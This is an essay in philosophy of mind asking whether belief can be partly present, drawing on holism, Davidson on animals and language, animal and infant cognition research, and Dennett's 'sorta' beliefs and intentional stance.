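Pessin's *In Defense of Conceptual Holism* (1995) replies to Fodor and Lepore that holism has these problems in principle but can avoid them in practice. Many holists respond similarly, giving up the idea that people share exactly the same beliefs. Ruth and her neighbour may not mean exactly the same thing by "dog", but they agree about so much that he can understand her well enough to argue with her.

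On Stich's theory of what "believes" means, someone who says that Mrs. T believes McKinley was assassinated is saying that she is in a belief state similar to the one the speaker would normally express with the words "McKinley was assassinated". This is true early in her illness and becomes less and less true as the illness progresses.

Stich describes three ways in which beliefs can be similar. They can have similar causes and effects, they can have similar beliefs around them, and the words people use to express them can refer to the same things. A speaker's purposes affect which of these matters most. Suppose a girl called Alice can recite "E = mc²" but knows no physics. Two quiz show producers who don't want her to win the grand prize might reject a question about Einstein's equation, saying that she knows that E = mc². If someone needed her to use the equation to solve a problem, we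 would be inclined to say that she doesn't believe it at all. He compares this to asking whether the Soviet Union is more like Canada or Cuba. The natural answer is Canada in a conversation about climate, and Cuba in one about political systems.

This explains why people's judgments about such cases vary so much. It also means that what Alice believes depends partly on the interests of whoever is talking about her. Stich doesn't assume that such a notion will be useful in a scientific psychology, and he leaves open the possibility that there are no beliefs. Aydede (1993), in *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism*, objects that Stich's proposed replacement for belief-based psychology has the same problems of holism, vagueness and dependence on the observer.

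Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, argue that similarity can't replace sameness. Things that are the same are the same in every respect, while things that are only similar are similar in some respect, and it can matter a great deal which. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is not true of a Nixon in a coma. An imitation diamond is made to resemble a real one, but it won't satisfy someone who wants a diamond. A landscape with a tiger may look much like one without, but telling them apart is a large part of what minds are for.

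They apply this to the way we explain actions. If Ruth wants a beer and believes that she will have one only if she goes to the kitchen, she will probably go to the kitchen. The explanation fails if what she wants is merely similar to what she thinks the kitchen will provide. I think a holist has a fair answer to this, but only for one person at one time. Ruth's desire and her belief draw on the same network, so both can be about beer in exactly the same sense. The answer doesn't help with explanations that compare Ruth with other people, or with herself last year.

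Holists also risk circularity when they explain how two people's beliefs can be similar. Saying that Ruth and her neighbour have similar beliefs about cats because they both believe that cats are mammals and make good pets assumes that they mean the same by "mammal" and "pet". If all their beliefs fix what they mean, they don't. A holist can instead try to measure similarity by dividing content into two parts, as Ned Block and others do. One part depends on a belief's connections and the other on what it refers to in the world. Ruth's beliefs and her neighbour's can then match in reference even though their connections differ, and we can count the matches. But this measure relies on sameness of reference, which is the kind of sameness that atomists wanted to start with.

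### A chain of believers

Suppose holists solve all this and can count shared connections. Take the same list of twenty beliefs connected with McKinley's assassination and number them 1 to 20. Eleven people, each from a later generation than the last, all say "McKinley was assassinated", and each has ten of the connected beliefs. The first person has beliefs 1 to 10. The second, who learned about McKinley from the first, has beliefs 2 to 11. The third has beliefs 3 to 12, and so on, until the eleventh has beliefs 11 to 20.

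| Person | Connected beliefs | Shared with the first person | Shared with the eleventh person |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1–10 | 10 | 0 |
| Second | 2–11 | 9 | 1 |
| Sixth | 6–15 | 5 | 5 |
| Tenth | 10–19 | 1 | 9 |
| Eleventh | 11–20 | 0 | 10 |

In a chain of eleven people, each person shares nine connections out of ten with the next, which looks like enough for them to understand each other, agree and disagree. But the first and the eleventh share none. If nine out of ten were enough for having the same belief, each person would have the same belief as the next, and so the first would have the same belief as the eleventh. Similarity, unlike sameness, does not carry along a chain like this. Fodor and Lepore themselves remark that similarity of meaning probably doesn't.

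Changing the pass mark doesn't help. If seven out of ten is enough, the first person matches the fourth and the fourth matches the seventh, but the first and the seventh share only four beliefs. Only a pass mark of ten out of ten avoids the problem, and that again requires exact sameness.

So a holist who relies on similarity can say that each generation passed its belief on to the next, but not that the last generation has the belief the first one had. The same goes for one person who slowly changes her mind over a long life. This may not be a serious problem. In a string of villages, people can understand the dialect of the next village even though people at the two ends can't understand each other, and linguists can describe this without claiming that everyone speaks exactly the same way. But a psychologist who wants to generalise about everyone who believes that McKinley was assassinated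 has to say whose version of the belief is the standard, and some people who count as believers by one standard won't count by another.

Like Ani and Sanjay, the people in the chain differ in what they believe, not in how fully they believe it. The sixth person scores only five out of ten by either the first person's standard or the eleventh's, yet she has ten connected beliefs, as they do. Mrs. T at the end of her life had hardly any connected beliefs, whoever we compare her with. To support the idea that a belief can be partly present, holism needs a standard that doesn't vary with the person making the comparison.

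### If only some connections count

The other half of Fodor and Lepore's dilemma concerns those Ludwig calls molecularists, who say that a belief depends on a limited cluster of others. On their view, Mrs. T needs to know that assassinated people die in order to believe that McKinley was assassinated, but she doesn't need to know where he was shot. Ruth can change her mind about whether dogs make good pets and still be thinking about dogs, provided that this belief isn't in the cluster.

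Fodor and Lepore ask how to separate the connections that fix a belief's content from those that don't. The traditional answer is that some sentences, such as "Assassinated people are dead", are true because of what their words mean alone, while the truth of others, such as "McKinley was shot in Buffalo", also depends on how the world is. Philosophers call the first kind analytic and the second synthetic, and Quine argued in 1951 that there is no principled distinction between them. If he was right, the critics say, anyone who accepts that some connections fix content has no good reason to deny that all of them do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the reasoning in three steps: some of an expression's inferential connections are part of its meaning; if some are, then all are; so all of them are.

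The middle step is the weak one. Failing to find a line between two groups doesn't show that everything belongs to one of them, as Block's remark about bald men makes clear. Philosophers since Quine have also become more hopeful about finding a workable version of the distinction, though it is still controversial. Even if every connection helps to fix content, it doesn't follow that every change in the connections changes the content. That would follow only if each different set of connections produced a different content, and Jackman's comparison with elections shows how this further assumption could be false.

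There is another way to go wrong here. Ludwig discusses a distinction that Fodor and Lepore draw between two claims:

- There are particular other beliefs that you must have in order to believe that McKinley was assassinated.
- To believe that McKinley was assassinated, you must have some other beliefs, whichever they are.

Fodor and Lepore think that only the stronger claim, about particular beliefs, is very interesting, and Ludwig agrees, because the weaker one doesn't describe how content depends on other content. Someone could meet its requirement with a few beliefs about the weather.

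But there is a position between these two. Davidson thought that believing a cat went up a tree requires many beliefs about trees, but no particular one on his list. Suppose, likewise, that believing that McKinley was assassinated requires any twelve of the twenty connected beliefs. No single one of the twenty is then essential, but any two believers must share at least four, since twelve and twelve make twenty-four and there are only twenty. Three believers, however, might have no connected belief that all three share, because each can lack a different part of the list. If ten were enough, even two believers might have no connected beliefs in common, like the people at the ends of the chain. So a requirement of this kind can tie a belief to its subject without making any connection true by definition.

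Other defenders of a limited cluster think the believer's own psychology determines which beliefs belong to it. Pacherie's *Holophobia* argues that the more radical kinds of holism can be defeated with a distinction weaker than the analytic-synthetic one Quine attacked, based on what a person's cognitive system *treats* as if it were analytic. When Mrs. T was well, she would presumably have revised her opinion about where McKinley was shot if a newspaper had contradicted it, but she would have suspected a misprint if it had reported that he was assassinated and survived. This difference is real whether or not any sentence is strictly true by definition. But people may differ in what they treat as analytic, so two people could share a belief only approximately.

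Akeel Bilgrami lets the cluster change with the situation. People have very different beliefs about sugar, but when someone offers Ruth sugar for her coffee, the only beliefs that matter are that it is sweet and has a certain look and taste. She and her host share those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this works less well when people disagree, because then one of them has a relevant belief that the other lacks. Bilgrami can leave the disputed belief out of the cluster, but that belief may be what explains why they behave differently.

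Fodor and Lepore's alternative, atomism, also has less support than it may seem to. *Atomism, Pluralism, and Conceptual Content* (2020) examines three arguments for atomism and concludes that their evidence fits equally well with a "localist" view, on which concepts have an inner structure and complex contents. Refuting holism is therefore not enough to establish that no other beliefs count.

The cluster view doesn't by itself settle what happened to Mrs. T.'s belief. If one connection is essential, such as the one between assassination and death, her belief ended when she lost that connection. If she needed any twelve of the twenty connections, it ended when she went from twelve to eleven. But nobody has a reason for choosing twelve over eleven or thirteen, and she could reason about McKinley almost as well with eleven as with twelve. Anyone who holds this numerical version must again choose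 between a hidden cut-off, a range of borderline cases and degrees of believing.

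## Are animals and infants halfway to having beliefs?

Mrs. T had many beliefs about McKinley and then lost them. A dog or a baby has never had many beliefs about anything. If believing comes in degrees, dogs and babies look like the obvious cases of believing a little, but Davidson thought they had no beliefs at all.

Davidson's example was Malcolm's dog, which barks up the oak while the cat is in the maple. Davidson denies on holist grounds that the dog believes anything about a tree. He also asks whether the dog thinks the cat went up the same tree as last time. We could ask a person this, but Davidson finds the question hard to make sense of when it is about a dog. He says that wherever we start, we soon reach beliefs the dog would need to have but that we have no idea how to test for.

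This objection still allows a dog to have a few beliefs, perhaps half a dozen about trees, such as that cats climb them and that they stay where they are. Davidson himself writes that holism suggests only that "there probably can't be much thought without language". He needed another argument to show that there can't be any thought without language.

### The coin in the pocket

Davidson's further argument goes like this:

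1. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of a belief.
2. It has the concept of a belief only if it understands that a belief can be wrong.
3. It understands that a belief can be wrong only if it can communicate in a language.
4. So a creature without language has no beliefs.

Davidson supports step 1 with an example about surprise. Suppose he believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds no coin. He stops believing that he has a coin, but to be surprised he must also notice that his earlier belief differs from his current one, which requires a belief about a belief. Davidson claims that any creature with enough beliefs to have one at all must be open to surprises of this kind.

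Davidson distinguishes between losing a belief and being surprised, but he gives little reason to think that a creature capable of the first must be capable of the second. If the dog looked round and saw the cat in the maple, it would presumably leave the oak for the maple. But it might just replace one belief with another, without any thought of having been wrong.

Davidson discusses a creature that seems to be surprised without having a language. The philosopher Donald Weiss imagined Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet who hatches on Earth and grows up alone. Arthur heats a piece of metal and tries to hammer it, but it stays hard. He paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss thinks this is strong evidence that Arthur has reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson agrees that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs, but says Weiss's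 description of the scene assumes what Weiss is trying to prove.

For step 3, Davidson argues that communication is enough for understanding error. Two people who disagree about whether the candle is out must both be thinking of the same candle and understand that what they say can be false. But the step also requires that nothing else would be enough, and he writes that he doesn't know how to show this. He offers an analogy instead. A man who could never move from one spot could tell in which direction things lay but not how far away they were, because to work out the distance he would need to look from two places. Davidson suggests that two creatures who talk to each other have something like a second viewpoint, and that this gives them the idea of how things really are.

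Davidson seems to have denied that animals think, though Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, argues that he denied only that we could ever confirm it. In Couto's favour, Davidson calls his case in *Thought and Talk* a proposal that we need not accept. But in *Rational Animals* he recalls giving at least ten talks called "Why Animals Can't Think", and says he was arguing that only creatures with a language can think. He also says that we can go on explaining what animals do in terms of beliefs while recognising that they don't actually have any.

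Couto also discusses animals that seem to understand error. Young vervet monkeys often give an alarm call for the wrong thing, and adults then appear to correct them. Davidson responds to cases like this by arguing that correcting a creature's behaviour doesn't teach it that the behaviour was incorrect. He compares toilet training a child or a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow.

Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), argues that the trouble lies in the phrase "concept of belief", which could mean at least three things:

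- the understanding that psychologists test by asking children what someone with a false belief will do
- a bare sense that the world is independent of oneself
- an ability to attribute mental states to others, which falls somewhere between the other two

She argues that, on each reading, evidence from children and animals makes at least one premise false, and that the premises are all true only if the meaning changes from one to another. On the most demanding reading, having beliefs requires passing the psychologists' test, so most three-year-olds would have no beliefs, even though they can talk. On the least demanding, it requires only a sense that things exist independently. Creatures without language might meet that requirement, since many of them search for things they can no longer see.

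Roskies also points out that Davidson would still attribute beliefs to a person who kept silent, by interpreting what the person did. So Davidson needs some independent reason for refusing to interpret what a dog does, and Roskies can't find one in his work.

### A missing vocabulary

In *The Emergence of Thought* (1999), Davidson wrote that a stage without thought comes before a stage with thought, both in the history of the species and in the life of each child. But he said that we lack "a satisfactory vocabulary for describing the intermediate steps", and that this problem may be impossible to overcome.

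Davidson considered a child who has a few words and uses them in the right situations. We can describe the sounds she makes and what triggers them, as we might describe the weather, or we can say that she thinks there is a dog in the room. The first description seems to leave something out, and the second may credit her with too much.

Davidson's own remark suggests that the gap between having no thoughts and having some is in our words rather than in nature, because he takes it that there are steps between the two, and a child goes through them whether or not anyone can describe them. He describes some of them in another essay, where he says that a child begins with what will turn out to be one-word sentences, such as "mama", "no" and "blue", and learns that adults reward her for making the right sounds. She doesn't yet distinguish between what someone believes and what is so. Elsewhere,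 in a passage that Couto quotes, he writes of a learner's words and thoughts "when these become complex enough to deserve the term", and complexity comes in degrees even if a word either applies or doesn't.

But inventing a new word wouldn't solve the problem. If holism is true, saying that a child has a belief about dogs implies that she has many other beliefs. A word for the intermediate stage would have to specify which of these she has and what she can do with them. Biologists have no such difficulty with a tadpole that has grown back legs, because they can say which parts of a frog it has and which it lacks. *Davidson's Challenge*, a set of lecture slides on the origins of mind, similarly says that the problem isn't merely one of terminology, since both common sense and science have mostly designed their tools for describing minds with adults in view.

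### Simple beliefs and proto-beliefs

Glock (2000), in *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, defends the view that animals can have thoughts, but only simple ones. His position lies between those of lingualists, who say that creatures without language have no thoughts, and mentalists, who say that animals' thoughts differ from ours only in degree, because animals perceive different things. He finds Davidson's argument about the concept of belief unconvincing. He thinks that Davidson's other arguments, including the one from holism, help to show how far thought depends on language, but that none of them rules out simple thoughts.

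Glock grants that reporting these thoughts in our language is somewhat odd. When we say that the dog thinks the cat is up the tree, our word "tree" has connections with wood, leaves, paper and much else that plays no part in the dog's life. The report therefore suggests more than the dog thinks, and Glock can attribute much of Davidson's gap to our words.

This doesn't mean that the dog half believes that the cat is up the tree, because a simple belief can be a whole belief, just as a short sentence can be a whole sentence. Couto describes the intermediate position as the view that animals' thoughts differ from ours in kind, which makes it even harder to place them partway along a single scale.

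*Brutes believe not* (1988) assumes that believing involves practical reasoning that takes account of meanings. It says that chimpanzees apparently have states that resemble beliefs, which it calls proto-beliefs, but that most animals should be grouped with flies, which obviously have no beliefs. Ducks, for example, can estimate how many things are in front of them, but this ability is tied much more closely to perception than counting is. On this view, a duck is no closer to believing that there are six pieces of bread than a thermometer is to believing that it is cold, though the duck is far more complicated.

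In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (1979), Stich argued that the question has no determinate answer, because our concept of belief doesn't settle what to say about creatures so unlike us. Couto quotes him paraphrasing his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." Stich didn't mean that a dog has half of a belief. His later account of Mrs. T helps explain why the question has no determinate answer. The dog's state resembles the one Ruth would express by saying "The cat is up the tree" in some of its causes and effects, but the beliefs around it are very different. Whether the two states are similar enough depends on why someone is asking.

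### How much can an animal do with what it knows?

In *How to ascribe beliefs to animals* (2020), Starzak and Newen propose a way to measure how close an animal comes to having beliefs. They start from the fact that a human belief isn't tied to any one action. Whether Ruth goes to the fridge, for example, depends on what else she believes and wants.

Some ants carry dead ants out of the nest in response to the smell of oleic acid. Once we know that an ant has registered the smell, we know more or less what it will do. Starzak and Newen conclude that the ant has no belief about a death in the colony.

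The piping plover is a harder case. When a predator comes near its nest on foot, this bird pretends to have a broken wing, leads the predator away, and then flies off. It can learn that a particular person who walks past the nest is harmless. But it uses this information only to adjust when it puts on the display, so Starzak and Newen think that its representation of predators falls well short of a belief.

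They give these conditions for having a belief:

- The animal has information that is sufficiently separate from its wants, and that it can combine with other information and with different wants.
- The information has parts, such as one that stands for an object and another for a property.
- The animal is sensitive to new information, can sort it into categories, and adjusts what it already has in the light of new evidence.

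Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020) lists four criteria for having beliefs. Animals can meet these criteria to different extents, and the same animal can meet them more fully on one subject than on another. For example, vervet monkeys respond to eagles, snakes and leopards with a fixed kind of escape for each predator, but they use what they know about who is related to whom in many different ways.

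The grey parrot Alex illustrates the condition about parts. He could classify the same object as red, as round and as wooden, so he didn't just have one response to the whole object.

Starzak and Newen's most detailed example is rats in an eight-armed maze. The rats learn that if there is ordinary food in arm 2 in the morning, there will be chocolate in arm 7 at midday. Starzak and Newen think the best explanation of the rats' behaviour is that they represent the kind of food, the place and the time separately, and can combine them in new ways. Following this one rule could be a mere habit, and earlier experiments found that some rats follow rigid routines while others use landmarks. But rats can also learn new rules of this kind quickly, ignore some arms in some tasks, and treat one maze as two separate sets of three arms.

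Does this credit the rats with too much? In the nineteenth century, George Romanes claimed that dogs had a general idea of what is good to eat. Conwy Lloyd Morgan replied that a dog need only recognise particular things as good to eat. Psychologists later took Morgan's rule, that one shouldn't appeal to a higher mental ability if a lower one will do, as a ban on talk of animal minds. Curry (2023) argues in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief* that Morgan only meant researchers to properly consider simpler explanations first. On this reading, the rule counts against crediting rats with a general understanding of "if" and "then", but not against crediting them with separate information about food, places and times.

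Starzak and Newen's measure has an advantage over Stich's similarity because the number of ways a rat can use what it knows about arm 7 doesn't depend on who is asking or why. Their view is also compatible with holism, since that information becomes more useful as the rat gains other information to combine it with. They answer "Yes and no" to the question of whether animals have full beliefs. If a full belief must have no ties to particular behaviour, animals probably have no full beliefs, but people may not either. Their university's announcement was less cautious, and said that chimpanzees, some dogs, scrub jays and crows have beliefs.

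But Starzak and Newen also say that we understand reports of three-year-olds' beliefs relative to what three-year-olds can do. If a three-year-old believes that Uncle Bob is coming tomorrow, this explains why she is painting him a picture, even though she couldn't say what an uncle is. If we did the same for rats, a rat could fully believe, by the standard for rats, that there is chocolate in arm 7. Whether it is halfway to a belief would then depend on whether we measure it against other rats or against adult humans.

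As Starzak and Newen describe it, Peter Carruthers's rival explanation of the evidence is that beliefs are always fully separate from wants, and that species differ in flexibility because they differ in working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. A dog could then have whole beliefs but be able to work with only a few at a time. It might behave just as it would if its beliefs were partial, so experiments that measure only flexibility can't show which explanation is right. Starzak and Newen prefer their own account because they think information is more likely to have separated from wants gradually during evolution. *Brutes believe not* rejects this kind of reasoning because even closely related species can use very different tricks.

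### Looking for hidden toys

Rakoczy complains that philosophers have left developmental psychologists with nothing to describe. If Davidson is right, there is nothing mental between the way iron responds to damp and the reasoning of adults who can speak. If Fodor is right, children think in an inner language from the start, and learning to speak just lets them put their thoughts into words. Rakoczy wants to allow for "half-formed minds", and begins with what babies know about objects.

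At about eight months, babies start searching for a toy that disappears behind a screen. At about eighteen months, they can also track a toy that is moved while hidden. In one test, an experimenter hides a toy in a small container, then puts that container into two larger ones in turn, taking it out each time. Younger babies look in one place and give up. Eighteen-month-olds look in all three containers, as if they reasoned that if the toy isn't in one, it must be in another.

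Cats, dogs and monkeys reach the first of these stages, and great apes reach the second. This suggests that Malcolm's dog may have information about the cat that it can use to run to the oak, paw at the trunk and bark, but not to work out that a cat which isn't in the oak must be in the maple. If so, the dog can do some of what a person who believed the cat was up the oak could do, and we can say what it can't do.

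In another test, a baby sees one object go into a box and a different object come out and go back in. She then finds only one object in the box. From about ten to twelve months, babies keep searching for the other one. The babies who do so tend to understand more words, but language can't be necessary, because monkeys and apes do as well as one-year-olds on tasks like this.

Babies also seem to understand something about why people act. In an experiment by György Gergely and colleagues, babies watched a woman switch on a light with her head. When her hands had been free, most of the babies later used their heads too, but when her hands had been busy, most used only their hands.

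It is hard to call all this a mere response to stimuli, but it doesn't follow that the babies have beliefs in Davidson's sense. He allows that a creature without thoughts can learn and apply what it has learned to new cases. But the experiments also show an order in which particular abilities appear, which is the kind of description he said we lacked.

The most convincing case of a belief that is only partly present comes from babies under eight months. They don't search for a hidden toy, but studies of their attention as objects disappear and reappear have found that they are sensitive to hidden objects well before eight months. Does such a baby believe that the toy is behind the screen? She reacts in one of the ways we would expect if she believed it, but she doesn't act on it. This isn't a matter of confidence, since nothing suggests that she thinks the toy is only fairly likely to be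 there. A dispositionalist can say that she has part of the dispositional profile and will acquire more of it in the following months. A representationalist can answer that she already has the whole belief but can't yet plan a search, or that she has only an expectation in her visual system and no belief at all.

Language changes what children can do with what they know. Starzak and Newen suspect that one-year-olds would do about as well as rats in the eight-arm maze, though they admit that nobody has made the comparison. A five-year-old would understand much better that whether there is chocolate in arm 7 depends on what was in arm 2, and an adult could draw many further conclusions from it. Yet we could use the same sentence to say what all of them believe.

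### Where do beliefs begin?

If there is no sharp line between babies and adults, there may be none between species either. *The Lower Bounds of Belief* (2026), the abstract of a talk for a conference in Utrecht, argues that a vast number of species probably have beliefs, but that it is unclear where the lower limit lies. It proposes two tests. The animal must have some representations with a language-like structure, and it must form, store and update them much as people do.

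Some of the evidence for the second test comes from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions. People tend to value something more if they worked hard for it, and to think less of an option after rejecting it. Researchers have observed both tendencies in other species. For the first test, the abstract cites signs of logical reasoning in several species and tentative evidence that bees can represent things abstractly. But the features that make up a language-like structure can occur separately, as can the features of human belief, so a species that has only some of them is a borderline case.

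According to the abstract, the boundary is fuzzy because belief is a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature whether or not anyone has a word for it. This can't be the whole explanation, because some natural kinds have sharp boundaries. An atom is gold if and only if it has 79 protons. The boundary is fuzzy because belief, on this account, is a cluster of features that usually occur together but don't have to. If psychologists found a single mechanism that produced the whole cluster, they might also find that each species either has that mechanism or lacks it.

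Curry thinks that people use "belief" both for a pattern in how a creature acts and reacts, and for an inner state that cognitive scientists suppose helps to produce its behaviour. At 7:28 one evening, he writes, his cats are meowing because they believe that it is dinner time, though he doesn't feed them until nine. The cats might fit the pattern even if nothing in their heads works like the supposed inner state. They would then have a belief in one sense but not the other, and it would be a mistake to call that half a belief.

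## What does Dennett mean by a “sorta” belief?

Dennett's example of a partly present belief is a five-year-old girl who says "Daddy is a doctor". She can talk, so Davidson's argument against attributing beliefs to the dog doesn't apply to her. She is also sincere, confident and right, but in *Who's Your Daddy?*, a short talk recorded for Big Think, Dennett still asks whether she really believes it.

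He asks whether she would have to know what doctors do, how a doctor differs from a quack, or that doctors have degrees and licences. He doubts that she even knows what a daddy is. If she is a fairly typical five-year-old, she could probably conclude from what she says that:

- there is a doctor in her family
- her father helps people who are ill
- he might know what to do about a cut knee
- a friend who says "No, he isn't" is wrong

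But she probably couldn't work out that:

- her father passed exams and has a licence that he could lose
- a man who sells useless pills from a van, and calls himself a doctor, isn't one
- her aunt, who has a doctorate in history, isn't the person to ask about the knee

Dennett says that she doesn't believe it "full bore" because she doesn't know enough about doctors, not because she lacks conviction. He concludes that belief comes in degrees because comprehension does.

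To reach this conclusion, Dennett also has to assume that no particular amount of understanding is the amount a belief requires. Height comes in degrees, but being tall enough to go on a roller coaster doesn't. Belief might work the same way, with the child's belief complete as soon as the child understands enough. The two lists make Dennett's assumption plausible. Knowing about licences can't be what makes the difference, since people believed that their neighbours were doctors long before licences existed, and it is hard to make a better case for anything else on the lists. Someone could still insist on a hidden threshold, like the thirteenth loss in Mrs. T's case, but couldn't explain why it should be there.

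Another way to resist Dennett is to say that the girl fully believes something simpler, perhaps that her father makes ill people better. Glock says something similar about animals. On this view, though, the girl replaces one belief with another when she hears about medical school at eight, whereas we would normally say that she has learned more about something she already believed. The simpler belief also raises the same question, since she has only a rough idea of what illness is.

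Dennett adds that perhaps nobody fully believes anything. In *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, an essay in *The Atlantic* in June 2012, he says that a small child "sorta understands" her own sentence about her father, and that he himself sorta understands "E = mc²". Even the girl's father might hesitate over whether a surgeon who has lost his licence is still a doctor. A critic could answer that Dennett sets the standard too high, because it seems absurd that nobody fully believes that snow is white. But Dennett needs only the weaker claim that the father understands much more than his daughter does, whether or not anyone could understand everything.

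### No first mammal

Dennett also has a general reason for expecting belief to have no sharp beginning. It comes from an argument about mammals in his book *Freedom Evolves* (2003), which Pollack quotes in *Rings and Bridges* (2006). It goes like this:

1. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother.
2. If there have ever been any mammals, there have been only finitely many.
3. But if there has been even one, then by step 1 its mother, its grandmother, its great-grandmother and so on without end were all mammals, so there have been infinitely many.
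4. So there have never been any mammals.

Mammals obviously exist, and step 2 is true because life on Earth had a beginning. So the fault must lie in step 1, even though nobody can point to a mammal whose mother wasn't one. The puzzle has the same form as the one about Mrs. T, with generations in place of lost beliefs. A biologist could define mammals by a single feature, such as the jaw joint, but some fossil animals have both the older kind of joint and the mammal kind. Dennett answers that "sorta mammals" existed before mammals did.

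The same argument can be made about believers as about mammals. Our distant ancestors were single cells, which hardly anyone would call believers. Each generation was much like the one before, so there needn't have been a first believer whose parents believed nothing. Pollack applies the argument to aboutness in general, and sees no reason why it couldn't have arisen gradually.

The argument does more to answer an objection than to prove that belief comes in degrees. It shows that our failure to find a first believer doesn't mean belief never evolved. But gradual causes can have sudden effects. Water cooled a tenth of a degree at a time stays liquid for a long while and then freezes. Similarly, someone who thinks belief is all or nothing can say that brains changed in small steps until one step made belief possible. Davidson could accept everything the argument establishes, since he agreed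 that there are steps between having no thoughts and having some.

Gradual evolution can also leave wide gaps between living species, because most of the intermediate forms have died out. Dennett came to see a gap between humans and all other animals. According to Clatterbuck's *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions* (2018), his *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) argues that we shouldn't credit a creature with comprehension if mere competence would explain its behaviour, and concludes that only humans genuinely comprehend. Clatterbuck points out that such a rule depends on strong assumptions about what kinds of minds there are and how they evolve. Dennett's conclusion is also hard to reconcile with his 2012 essay, which denies that there is a principled line above which true comprehension begins. Perhaps he just means a great deal of comprehension when he calls it "genuine".

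### Taking a mind apart

Dennett's other general argument is about how one might build a mind. We can't explain how people see or understand things by imagining a homunculus, a little man in the head who looks at what the eyes send in, because we would then need another little man inside the first one's head. In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett replaced the homunculus with a committee whose members are each less clever than the homunculus. He quotes the passage in *Competition in the brain* (2008) and says he still thinks it is basically right.

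The passage describes a programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English. She begins by dividing the work among subsystems that evaluate, remember, tell things apart and supervise each other. These still sound like little people, so she divides the work of each among simpler subsystems, and keeps dividing until the parts only have to pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do. Because no part does the whole job, the explanation avoids an endless series of little people.

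Dennett finds the same method in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. At that time computers were people, many of them women, who did calculations. Turing broke their work into steps so simple that a person could carry them out without understanding anything. If a clerk had trouble telling two long rows of nines apart, for example, she could compare a few digits at a time. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (2009), Dennett compares this with natural selection, which produces well-designed animals without understanding how to make them.

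In the *Atlantic* essay he starts at the bottom and works up, using "sorta" at every level.

| Level | What it does | What it sorta understands |
|---|---|---|
| Central processor | Adds two numbers on command and puts the sum in the right place | Addition |
| Operating system | Finds and fixes errors of transmission | That it is checking for errors |
| Chess program | Responds to threats to its queen | That its queen is in danger |
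| IBM's Watson | Answers questions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | The questions |

Dennett uses "sorta" to keep track of both what a part is and what it does. An engineer could describe every switch in a processor without mentioning arithmetic. But people who write operating systems only need to know that the processor adds. They can treat it as something that understands the command "add", which is close enough to the truth for their work. People who write chess programs can treat the operating system in the same way. Dennett calls this use of the word "the sorta operator". He thinks that if we keep combining parts that sorta understand things, we eventually get something that deserves to be called comprehending.

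In *Intuition Pumps* (2013), Dennett compares saying that part of a brain "sorta" believes something to putting a comment on a few lines of code. A programmer might write "check whether the queen is under attack" beside the instructions that do the checking. The comment tells other programmers what the instructions are for, but the computer ignores it, and the instructions contain no such sentence. Likewise, Dennett doesn't mean that the part of the brain contains a faint or unfinished sentence, so Schwitzgebel's puzzle about what it would mean to half-store a representation isn't a problem for him.

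But the parts of a system that understands may not understand anything themselves. The computer scientist John McCarthy made this point in *Comments on Brainstorms* (1981), where he wrote that understanding is a quality of the whole system. A house is made of bricks, but a brick isn't partly a house. If McCarthy is right, Dennett has explained how a machine could understand English without a little man inside it, but he hasn't shown that there is anything between understanding and not understanding. Dennett could reply that a processor does a simpler version of what Turing's clerks did, whereas a brick doesn't do a simpler version of what a house does. This reply works well for addition, but it is less clear what a simpler version of believing that McKinley was assassinated would be, or which part of a brain would do it.

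Dennett has also revised the argument. He used to imagine the parts of the brain as an orderly bureaucracy, but by 2008 he thought neurons compete with each other for energy, raw materials and influence. He doesn't think this makes them conscious, and says that if single neurons are conscious, so is athlete's foot. Gesell and De Brigard (2018) argue that his revised view in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* brings out a tension between two ways of explaining behaviour that he had always distinguished, the design stance and the intentional stance.

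### Half a dozen beliefs

Dennett introduced these terms in *Intentional Systems* (1971), where he describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, we trace the electrical currents through its circuits, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, we assume the computer is working properly and follow the steps of its program. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational player that has information about the board and wants to win, and expect it to make the best move. Dennett thought the best chess programs were already too complicated for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

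Anyone who takes the intentional stance has to attribute several states at once. Suppose a mouse can see a cat on its left and cheese on its right. We expect it to go right because we assume it knows where both are, wants the cheese, and wants to avoid the cat. As with Ruth and the beer, we couldn't predict where it will go from its beliefs alone. Dennett adds that we have to assume it believes what follows from its other beliefs, or we couldn't rule out its doing something "utterly stupid". So he is a holist about the mouse, as he is about the patient with the imaginary brother in Cleveland.

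But holism requires only that beliefs come in groups, and the groups can be small. Dennett's smallest example is a thermostat. In *True Believers*, he is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires. It can believe that the room is too hot or too cold, that the boiler is on or off, and that the way to warm the room is to turn the boiler on.

He then says that even this is too generous, because a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same control mechanism, attached to different equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. It would be more accurate to say it believes that the A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F, it should do K. In a house, A is the room, F is warm, G is cold and K is turning on the boiler. In a tank, A is the water level, F is high, G is low and K is opening a valve. Nothing inside the thermostat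 makes one reading better than the other, and its beliefs are about the boiler only because someone has attached it to one.

Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. We give it an eye that can see people huddling and shivering, an ear so people can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to work out that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It chooses its own fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer, and checks the weather stripping. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs it could do, since water in a tank doesn't shiver and trains don't have weather stripping to check. Eventually we can't imagine it working except in a place like this one. Dennett says that it then has beliefs about heat and this very room, but that there is "no magic moment" when it acquires them.

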